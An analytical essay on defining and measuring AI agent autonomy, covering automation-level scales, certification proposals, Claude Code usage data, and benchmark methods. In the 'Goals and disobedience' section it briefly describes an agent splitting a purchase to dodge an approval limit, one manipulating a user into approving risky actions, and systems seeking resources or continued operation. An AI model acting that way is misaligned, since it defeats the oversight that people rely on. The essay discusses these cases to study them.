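Individuals can be general even when the common factor is weak. In the maze data, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that some people were very general. Hernández-Orallo calculated that, with normally distributed abilities and difficulties, the average correlation between single tasks may be only about 0.47 even if every member of a population is perfectly general. Grouping the same tasks at random into larger tests can raise the average correlation above 0.99. The strength of the factor therefore depends partly on how testers group the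 tasks.

The common factor also depends on which models are in the sample. One chess program among 150 chatbots would hardly weaken it, but the factor would be no evidence that the chess program can write a letter. Adding hundreds of copies of the chess program would make the chatbots the unusual ones, although none of the systems had changed. With a fixed difficulty scale, each system's γ would stay the same.

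Factor analysis can also miss a weakness that all the models share. If every model fails a task, the scores on that task don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores and the task has no effect on the factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. A population of such models could have a very strong general factor even if none of them could remember what happened the day before.

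## What autonomy means for an AI system

An AI system's autonomy can mean what it may do without approval (permitted autonomy), what it can complete without help (unaided ability), or what it starts without a trigger (initiative). People often use "autonomy" for all three and then mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday meanings of "autonomous". The first is self-sufficiency, as when a person can live without help, and it is close to unaided ability. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as when a region runs its own affairs, and it is close to permitted autonomy. A machine can have either one without the other.

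Bradshaw and colleagues use this distinction to describe two opposite errors. Over-trust is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, and under-reliance is giving it less. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because the consequences of failure would have been so serious. I'm not sure this was an error, since nobody could go to Mars to repair a rover.

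### Three test cases

Suppose a company lets a weak agent issue refunds and edit customer records without approval. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time and a job takes 20 steps, it will finish only about 12% of jobs without a mistake. The company is over-trusting the agent by permitting it high autonomy despite its low unaided ability. The agent would score low on a test of what it can complete alone, although it could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

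A strong model has little autonomy if it needs approval for every action. It might be able to finish a week's work without help, but it has to wait for a person after each step. This limit comes from the software and rules around the model, so an administrator can remove it quickly. The limit can also disappear without any change to the rules. A person who approves 300 requests an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, and at that speed the agent is nearly acting alone.

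An agent that works for hours on request but does nothing between requests has high unaided ability, and often high permitted autonomy, but no initiative. An agent that checks a website for faults every morning on a timer also lacks initiative, because the clock triggers the check. If the agent writes a tutorial that nobody requested during one of these checks, whether that counts as initiative depends on how broadly one reads the original instruction. The tutorial looks like initiative if the agent was told to fix faults, but it is part of the job if the agent was told to improve the website.

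Engineers often use the word "initiative" more loosely. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) gives the example of a vehicle's health management system, which may take the "(bounded) initiative" of rerouting signals. A fault triggers the rerouting, so it isn't initiative in the stricter sense.

### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced the best-known early scale of automation. Fully autonomous robots were not yet possible, so the practical question was how a person and a computer should divide the work. In an MIT system from the same period, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut. The arm turned the nut, pulled, and turned it again if it was still stuck. The operator could take back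 control at any moment.

Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the human has decided |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the human approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it |
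| 7 | Does the whole job and always tells the human what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human |

Most of the scale concerns permission. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. Level 10 adds something like initiative, because the computer decides whether the job needs doing. The scale doesn't measure how well the computer does the job, so a good autopilot and a bad one can have the same level.

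Endsley and Kaber (1999) adapted the levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They studied intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, because people who only watch a machine can lose track of what is happening and perform badly when they have to step in.

The most familiar scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued it in 2014, and the current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 0 the car provides only warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking. At level 1 it controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both. At levels 0 to 2 the human is still the driver and must supervise constantly, "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016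 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a human must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car is still limited to certain conditions, but nobody has to take over within them. A level 5 car can drive anywhere a human could.

*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) still uses the scale to describe current self-driving cars. Waymo's cars don't need a passenger's help, but they remain at level 4 because they can drive only in certain places and at certain times. The last step on the scale therefore adds generality rather than freedom from human involvement. The top two levels of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale have a similar problem, since an agent at the lower of the two already does all tasks alone "in certain circumstances".

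### Objections to levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many military studies of autonomy levels and recommended in 2012 that the Defense Department abandon the levels. Its main argument is that a system can be at several levels at once, because a mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. That division can also change during the mission.

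An AI agent that writes software may have different levels of autonomy for different actions. It may edit files freely, need approval to publish anything, and have no permission to spend money. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it might be at level 7 for editing, level 5 for publishing and level 1 for spending. The average, between 4 and 5, would describe none of these well and would hide the agent's freedom to edit.

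Bradshaw and colleagues add that levels of autonomy don't always have a clear order, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. They also object that any rating depends on the setting. A home thermostat does its job without supervision, but it wasn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. Their last objection is that levels are based on dividing work between people and machines, although a machine that takes over one part often changes what the people have to do. A machine that works well alone can therefore still be a poor teammate if it can't coordinate with others.

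The Defense Science Board also describes practical harm from the levels. Military planners used them as a roadmap, treating each level as more advanced than the last. Designers then concentrated on the machine's functions instead of what the people and the machine had to achieve together. The resulting systems coped badly with unexpected conditions and needed extra staff to compensate.

Much of this criticism is about how people used the levels. The board itself says that Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing how human and machine interact at a given moment in a mission, and that later readers took it for a ranking of whole vehicles. The SAE scale avoids part of the problem because it rates whichever driving feature is engaged, so a car can be at level 2 on the highway and level 0 on the next street. Driving is also a single, fairly well-defined job, whereas people give general-purpose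 agents many kinds of work.

The board's proposed replacement has designers examine who uses each function, how the division of work changes over a mission, and which trade-offs each design choice creates. This analysis is useful to an engineer but takes too long for a buyer who has to compare 50 products. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) cites other researchers who consider levels vital for such comparisons. Assigning a separate level to each important function would probably keep most of the convenience of levels while meeting the board's strongest objection.

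### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and environment. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer throughout and always gets the same request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

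| Level and user's role | How the agent handles the request | The user's control | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports while the user plans and leads the work | Calls on the agent or approves its actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does the reading while the user forms hypotheses and analyzes data | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
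| 3: Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4: Approver | Chooses the sources, data and format itself, and asks for passwords or a final confirmation | Approves consequential actions and resolves problems the agent can't | Devin |
| 5: Observer | Does everything, and finds a way around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The AI Scientist |

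The roles describe the user, so "consultant" refers to the user here but to the AI on Morris and colleagues' scale.

The example supports the thesis only for lowering autonomy. A developer can make a capable agent ask more questions, and may have good reason to, such as letting the user learn the skill. Removing the questions from a weak agent is just as easy, but its reports will be bad. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy and claim only that developers can also design autonomy independently of capability.

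They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day and nobody checks its sums. Another agent may have dozens of tools but ask for feedback before using them, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore limit an agent's tools without also requiring it to ask permission, and vice versa.

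The five levels are harder to apply to the strong model that needs approval for every action. Approval before each action is a feature of level 1, but if the model makes the whole plan and the user only says yes or no, the user's role is closer to the approver's at level 4. The difficulty arises because the scale combines who plans the work with who authorizes it, and here the model plans while the user authorizes.

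The scale mostly does not measure initiative. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so even a level 5 agent starts when someone asks. If an agent began a project that nobody had requested, there would be no user whose role could determine the agent's level. A level 1 agent may offer search terms without being asked when the user opens a browser. It seems more proactive than an idle level 5 agent, although the user triggers the offer by opening the browser.

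The user can also be another AI system. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent and so becomes that agent's user. A level 1 agent could take all its instructions from a level 5 agent, with no person involved after the first request. A low autonomy level therefore guarantees human oversight only if the user is human.

### Autonomy certificates

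Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with it.

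Each certificate would cover a particular set of models, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, would require a renewal, though the certifier could review minor updates faster. Developers change prompts and tools often, so whether the scheme is practical might depend on the cost of renewals.

Certificates can help engineers combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it. Certificates could also improve company safety policies based only on whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone. Suppose one agent can earn money without help and another fails unless a user clicks "approve" once. A pass-or-fail test of unaided ability puts them in different categories, but their risks are similar if users will readily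 click.

I think a single maximum level would leave out too much. An agent that may search the web freely but needs approval for every payment could get the same certificate as one that may make payments freely and needs approval only to delete files. The level is also hard to verify, because the test Feng and colleagues suggest measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is closer to unaided ability than to permission.

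### Goals and disobedience

Some researchers reserve the word "autonomy" for machines that generate their own goals, a definition that Bradshaw and colleagues attribute to Michael Luck and others. This definition has to be applied carefully to current agents, because they constantly set themselves intermediate goals. The level 5 agent in the example chooses its own research questions, but only to answer the user's request. To have its own goals, it would have to pursue an end that nobody had given it. A system that did this could still be at level 1 if a person approved everything it did.

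An agent without goals of its own isn't necessarily safe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe wouldn't require a hostile machine. A system might seek resources or try to keep running because doing so helps it complete a task, though they stress that not every capable system must behave this way. Evidence that an agent has no hostile intentions is therefore little help in deciding how much freedom it should have.

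Disobedience is also distinct from autonomy. Suppose two agents need approval for any purchase over $100. One always asks, and the other splits a $300 purchase into four payments of $75. Both have the same permitted autonomy and the same level on every scale from Sheridan and Verplank to Feng and colleagues, but only the first respects the purpose of the limit. A chatbot that refuses a request also disobeys, but it is no more autonomous than one that complies. Pittman notes that a system's behavior in use can exceed the level its designers stated. That alone doesn't prove disobedience, because a fault or a badly written rule could have the same effect.

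An agent that acts without a required approval can leave a trace. Feng and colleagues raise a case that would be harder to detect, in which a misaligned agent gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The activity log would then show that a person had approved each action.

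## Measuring autonomy from code, usage records and tests

Each way of measuring autonomy captures only part of what happens between a person and an agent. Code shows which permissions a developer set, and usage records show what people and agents did with them. But a log can record that a person approved an action without recording whether that person read it first. Behavioral scales rate how a system acts during a job and between jobs. Tests such as METR's time horizon measure unaided ability.

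### Code inspection

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rate agents by reading their orchestration code, without running them. This code is the part of the scaffold that passes text between the model, its tools and the user. The method is inexpensive, and the agents can't do any damage during the assessment.

Their pilot covered ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes and then agreed on final ratings. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, determine the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. The numbers in brackets show how many applications got each rating.

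| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools for particular actions (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | A container that protects the host computer (2) | Access to the internet and the host computer (7) |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions (2) | Flexible, but with a maximum number of rounds (5) | No maximum (3) |
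| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Most ratings come from a few settings in the code. For example, an AutoGen agent's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Even "always" doesn't guarantee human input, because the agent can continue after a delay if the developer has set up an automatic reply.

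The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much lower for actions, at 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that don't belong to AutoGen. The human-in-the-loop rating also required judgment. Cihon and colleagues report that the applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that consults a person and others that don't. Their published rule gives such mixed cases the middle rating, but the consensus rating was the highest category for Dream Team and the lowest for GraphRAG.

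The oversight ratings mostly measure permitted autonomy. The ratings for actions and environment are closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency, since they depend on the agent's tools and access. None of the five ratings measures unaided ability, so all of them would stay the same if a developer replaced the model with a much weaker one.

Code also can't show how often an agent will ask for help, how carefully users will answer, or how the agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and the answer may depend on what the clicks do.

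Code inspection is useful for surveying many projects at once. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, searched 36,487 open-source projects for files that start a coding agent on a schedule or in response to an event. They confirmed that agents had run this way in 217 projects, or 0.6%. The true share is probably higher, because a project's files don't show whether a developer has scheduled an agent on a personal computer.

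A project can have the right file without running an agent. One project's automated workflow for sorting bug reports had started 6,290 times, but the agent had not started in any of the runs that Lulla and colleagues checked. In most of the 217 projects, events triggered the agent, usually to review a proposed code change. These agents don't start tasks on their own initiative, although they may have a lot of permitted autonomy.

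### Usage records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code to measure how long the agent works before it stops. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

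Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy because it also depends on the agent's speed and the size of the job. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. If generating text took up all of a 45-minute turn, the same work would take 18 minutes in fast mode, though the agent would be working no more or less independently. Dividing a job among several agents also shortens the turn, while a slow set of software tests lengthens it. The median turn length is also hard to interpret because Claude Code was gaining many new users, who tend to give it less freedom.

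Approval settings are a more direct measure of permitted autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

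That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Anthropic can't reliably connect separate requests into sessions for agents that its customers build, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Claude used the context of each call to score its autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it seems to be operating independently. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive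 chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

These scores measure how independent an action looks in its context, so they combine what an agent is allowed to do with what it does. Anthropic did not define each point on the scale, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging one on its own. Claude estimated that 73% of calls had a person involved in some way. Manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which would make the estimate too high. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the estimate could also be too low.

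### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The steady growth suggests people were getting longer stretches of work from models they already had, although gradual switching to new models could also smooth out the jumps.

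Claude Code use by Anthropic's own staff provides a second piece of evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the models also improved over those months, so these results don't show that the earlier models had unused ability.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, measured in human working time. The 99.9th percentile turn at the time of the study lasted about 42 minutes. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already have been close to the model's limit. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but still suggests that together they show people giving models less autonomy than the models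 can handle.

The 45-second median is also weak evidence of an overhang, because many requests are small. A model with a five-hour horizon fails half the time on five-hour tasks, which is a good reason to check its work earlier. An overhang is plausible, but these figures can't establish its size. A direct test would compare the same model's results on the same jobs with and without human intervention.

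### Later usage data

Independent records partly support Anthropic's figures. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their logs. Among the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters, so their habits may not be typical.

The two datasets differ on who stopped the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and treated these pauses as an important kind of oversight. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the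 code they kept. An agent can therefore write nearly all of a program under close direction, so its share of the code is another poor measure of autonomy.

A better approach is to measure who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, a difference that a single autonomy score would hide.

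The number of actions per prompt also measures how much work people delegate. The average was around ten. It was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. Novice sessions had about five actions per prompt and expert sessions had about 12. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value, the model and other factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step on its five-point expertise scale. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

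Developers' accounts also suggest that autonomy depends heavily on the user. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers rated how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities. The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Even for testing, 12% of respondents supervised the agent closely, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently. The developer's overall level and the activity's average together left about 70% of the variation unexplained. A product therefore has no single level of permitted autonomy that applies to all its users.

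In August 2026, a change in Claude Code's settings made approval rates harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Most of the requests were probably for routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they paid more attention to its plans than to each step.

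New sessions on several subscription plans now start in auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks any it flags as dangerous. This raises permitted autonomy because the agent needs a person's approval less often. A chart of manual approvals would show a sudden jump in autonomy in August without any change in the model.

The usage studies also leave out some of the most autonomous work. Anthropic's June figures cover only interactive sessions, and the company says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. The figures would not include an agent that starts every night on a schedule, for example.

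### The Autonomous Agency Scale

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tries to measure what an agent does when nobody is using it. The scale has seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, persistence over time, use of the environment, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. The rater gives each dimension two scores from 0 to 5, an Active score for work that a user has started and an Ambient score for idle periods.

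A level 0 system is inert. A level 1 system responds only to explicit triggers, a level 2 system follows preset rules or schedules, and a level 3 system adapts to its context. A level 4 system starts activity from its own internal state, and a level 5 system sets and revises its own goals.

A system must pass the Idle-Gap Test to get an Ambient score of 4. The rater removes every prompt, scheduled trigger and outside event, then observes whether the system still does anything that comes from its internal state. If it doesn't, its Ambient score can't exceed 3. Of these methods, this test comes closest to measuring initiative.

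Presgraves rated six systems and averaged their scores across the seven dimensions:

| System | Active | Ambient |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion system | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Apple Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Claude Code scored 4 for its use of the environment during a job, because it can edit files, run programs and direct other agents. In idle periods it scored 2 on two dimensions, because of scheduled runs, and 0 on the other five. The gap between its average scores during a job and in idle periods reflects a real difference that turn length and time horizons don't measure.

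Airi's high Ambient score is much less secure. A timer wakes Airi periodically, so arguably the timer triggers everything it does. Presgraves replies that a timer doesn't count as a trigger if it only provides computing time and the content comes from the system's internal state. This distinction has some merit, since every computer program depends on a clock in some sense. But it is hard to apply to language models, whose output is often unpredictable even when they follow a simple rule. For example, a model instructed to write something original every hour would produce varied content, though the schedule would clearly be the cause.

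A rater who rejects the distinction would give Airi at most 2 on the affected dimensions. If all six of its Ambient scores of 4 dropped to 2, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's.

The evidence for the ratings is also thin. Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater. He observed Airi for about 11 months, but scored the other five systems mainly from documentation, published prompts and product behavior as of May 2026. Documentation can show that a product has a scheduler, but not what the product would do during months of idle time. Presgraves calls these five ratings provisional.

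Another problem is that the averages include traits such as memory and emotional modeling, so a system could score higher by remembering a user's birthday without becoming any freer from human direction. The separate scores for each dimension are therefore more useful than the averages, as Presgraves also says.

### The initiative and decision-control score

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, calculate autonomy from a record of an agent's tasks. Their score combines two rates:

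Initiative rate = tasks the agent created / all tasks

Consultation rate = tasks that required consultation / all tasks

Autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and an organization can choose them to suit its needs. Suppose a user gives an agent three tasks and the agent divides them into five more, consulting the user about one. The initiative rate is 5/8 and the consultation rate is 1/8, so with equal weights the score is 0.75.

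"Initiative" here means how much of the planning the agent does, so the rate is closer to Anthropic's measure of who makes planning decisions. It does not mean starting activity without a trigger, because the agent in the example created its five tasks only after the user gave it the first three.

The score also depends on how finely the agent divides its work. If an agent splits the same job into 20 tasks instead of five and still asks one question, its score rises from 0.75 to 0.91. A program that works through a fixed list without creating any tasks or asking any questions gets 0.5.

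Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer try to limit the costs of excess stock and late orders. Language-model agents played all four roles. In each of 240 runs, a prompt told one agent to behave at one of five autonomy levels, which resemble Feng and colleagues' user roles. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83, so even prompts that called for close human control often produced high scores.

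Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and wholesaler were too uncertain to show an effect. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability and suggest tighter human oversight near the retail end. The experiment can't support that advice, because the simulated user approved every request and never offered any information.

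### One agent under each method

A hypothetical coding agent starts at 2 a.m. every night, looks for failing software tests and repairs the code. It can run any program inside a protective container, has a limit of 50 rounds and keeps a log. It works for 40 minutes, divides its one instruction into nine subtasks and asks no questions. An engineer reviews its changes in the morning. The table gives its likely ratings.

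| Method | Likely rating | What the rating mainly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Higher for actions and human in the loop, middle for the other three attributes | Permitted autonomy and access to tools |
| Turn length | 40 minutes, near the 99.9th percentile in early 2026 | Time without intervention, which also depends on speed and the size of the job |
| Claude's score for tool calls | Perhaps 7 or 8 out of 10 | How independent each action appears |
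| Autonomous Agency Scale, idle periods | No higher than 2 on any dimension | Initiative, which is absent because a clock starts the work |
| Initiative and decision-control score | 0.95 with equal weights | Planning by the agent and lack of consultation |
| Time horizon | Unknown without a separate test | Unaided ability |

The agent is near the top of one scale and in the lower half of another, although its behavior is the same in every row. The morning review might not affect any of the ratings, because it happens after the agent has stopped and may not appear in the agent's code.

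If the engineer requires the agent to get approval for each of its ten tasks, the human-in-the-loop rating falls to the lowest level, and the initiative and decision-control score falls from 0.95 to 0.45. Both would fall by the same amount even if the engineer approved every request without reading it.

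## Separating the three properties in one evaluation

If the engineer makes the nightly coding agent ask for approval, its autonomy ratings fall, but it is as good at repairing code as before. Cases like this suggest that autonomy and skill are separable. The argument has three premises:

1. What an agent may do without approval depends on settings and rules outside the model.
2. People can change those settings without changing the model.
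3. How well the agent can do a task depends on the model and its tools, not on who has to approve its actions.

If all three are true, autonomy can vary while skill stays the same.

The first two premises are easy to accept. The third, that approval never affects how well the agent does the job, is less clear. If a reviewer rejects a bad database command, the agent may try a better one and succeed partly because of the reviewer. The third premise therefore holds only when the reviewer's decisions give the agent no useful information.

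The conclusion, like Feng and colleagues' similar thesis, is also limited to permitted autonomy. It does not cover unaided ability, which removing an approval step does not by itself increase.

Permissions can also restrict a product to fewer tasks than its model can do. In this section, generality means the range of tasks a model can do, so a general model keeps the same generality when it is only allowed to handle refunds.

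### Reliability over many steps

An agent's ability to finish a job unaided depends on its skill, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing a 20-step job is 0.97^20, or about 54%.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step job | Longest job with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
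| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 97% | 54% | 22 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 97% to 99% triples the length of job it has a 50% chance of finishing, though a test of single steps shows only a two-point gain.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Neither assumption is quite true, because an agent probably tends to make the same mistake on the same task, as METR's repeated runs suggest, and agents catch some of their own mistakes.

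If the 97% agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability is 98.5% per step, and it finishes 74% of 20-step jobs. If it repairs nothing, but a person checks the work after step 10 and fixes whatever is wrong, only the last ten steps can ruin the job, so the success rate is 0.97^10, or 74%. The final scores are the same, although the agent that corrects itself can do more without help.

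### Autonomy defined by task complexity

Some definitions of autonomy depend on skill from the start. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, describe autonomy in words as the extent to which an agent can complete a task without direct human intervention. They then calculate it as

Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

where k is a level of task complexity, SR(k) is the agent's success rate at that level, and H is a threshold the user chooses, such as 80%. An agent's autonomy is therefore the greatest complexity it handles reliably.

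Wang and colleagues group an agent's recorded actions, such as mouse clicks, into small steps with a purpose, then group those into larger steps. They measure a task's complexity by the number of small steps it contains. They don't use human working time because it depends on the ability of the people doing the task, and they don't count raw actions because those depend on the agent's tools. As a check, a language model compared tasks at adjacent levels and rated the higher one more complex in 82.6% of cases. This is fair support for the measure, though the order was wrong or unclear in about one case in six.

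Wang and colleagues applied the method to the available records of agents on 43 benchmarks. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had a complexity above 6. Although benchmarks concentrate on software engineering, agents' success in it fell sharply as complexity rose, while they reached higher levels in design. Agents did well on self-contained mental work but had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. On a few coding benchmarks, the scaffold OpenHands did better than SWE-agent at medium complexity, and Claude models did better than GPT models.

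The definition gives users a number they can act on. If an agent falls below 80% on "implement a reinforcement algorithm", the user can split the job and give the agent a simpler part. The definition also explains how the same agent can automate a small task and only assist with a large one.

However, the formula has no term for human involvement, so "unaided ability" would be a better name for what it measures. If every step succeeds independently 97% of the time, the agent's autonomy level at an 80% threshold is 7. At 99% per step, it is 22. In this simple case, step reliability alone determines the level at a given threshold. A strong model would get a high level even if a person had to approve every action, and a weak agent would get a low one even if it had free access to customer records.

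Taking the maximum can also give an agent a high autonomy level when it is unreliable on simpler tasks. An agent that succeeds on 85% of tasks at levels 1 to 3, 60% at level 4 and 80% at level 5 gets an autonomy level of 5. Such a dip is plausible when there are few complex tasks to average over.

### Scaffolds and tools

Even an agent's unaided ability depends on both the model and its scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. On another benchmark, it cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model.

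Some of these differences may be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's result on 15 customer-service tasks by four tasks, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same setup changed its result by two.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds on software repairs, including 45 hard tasks, and compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of a rerun. Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, and 37 and 38 in the other two scaffolds.

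*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold had a similarly small effect on success with three open-weight models in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

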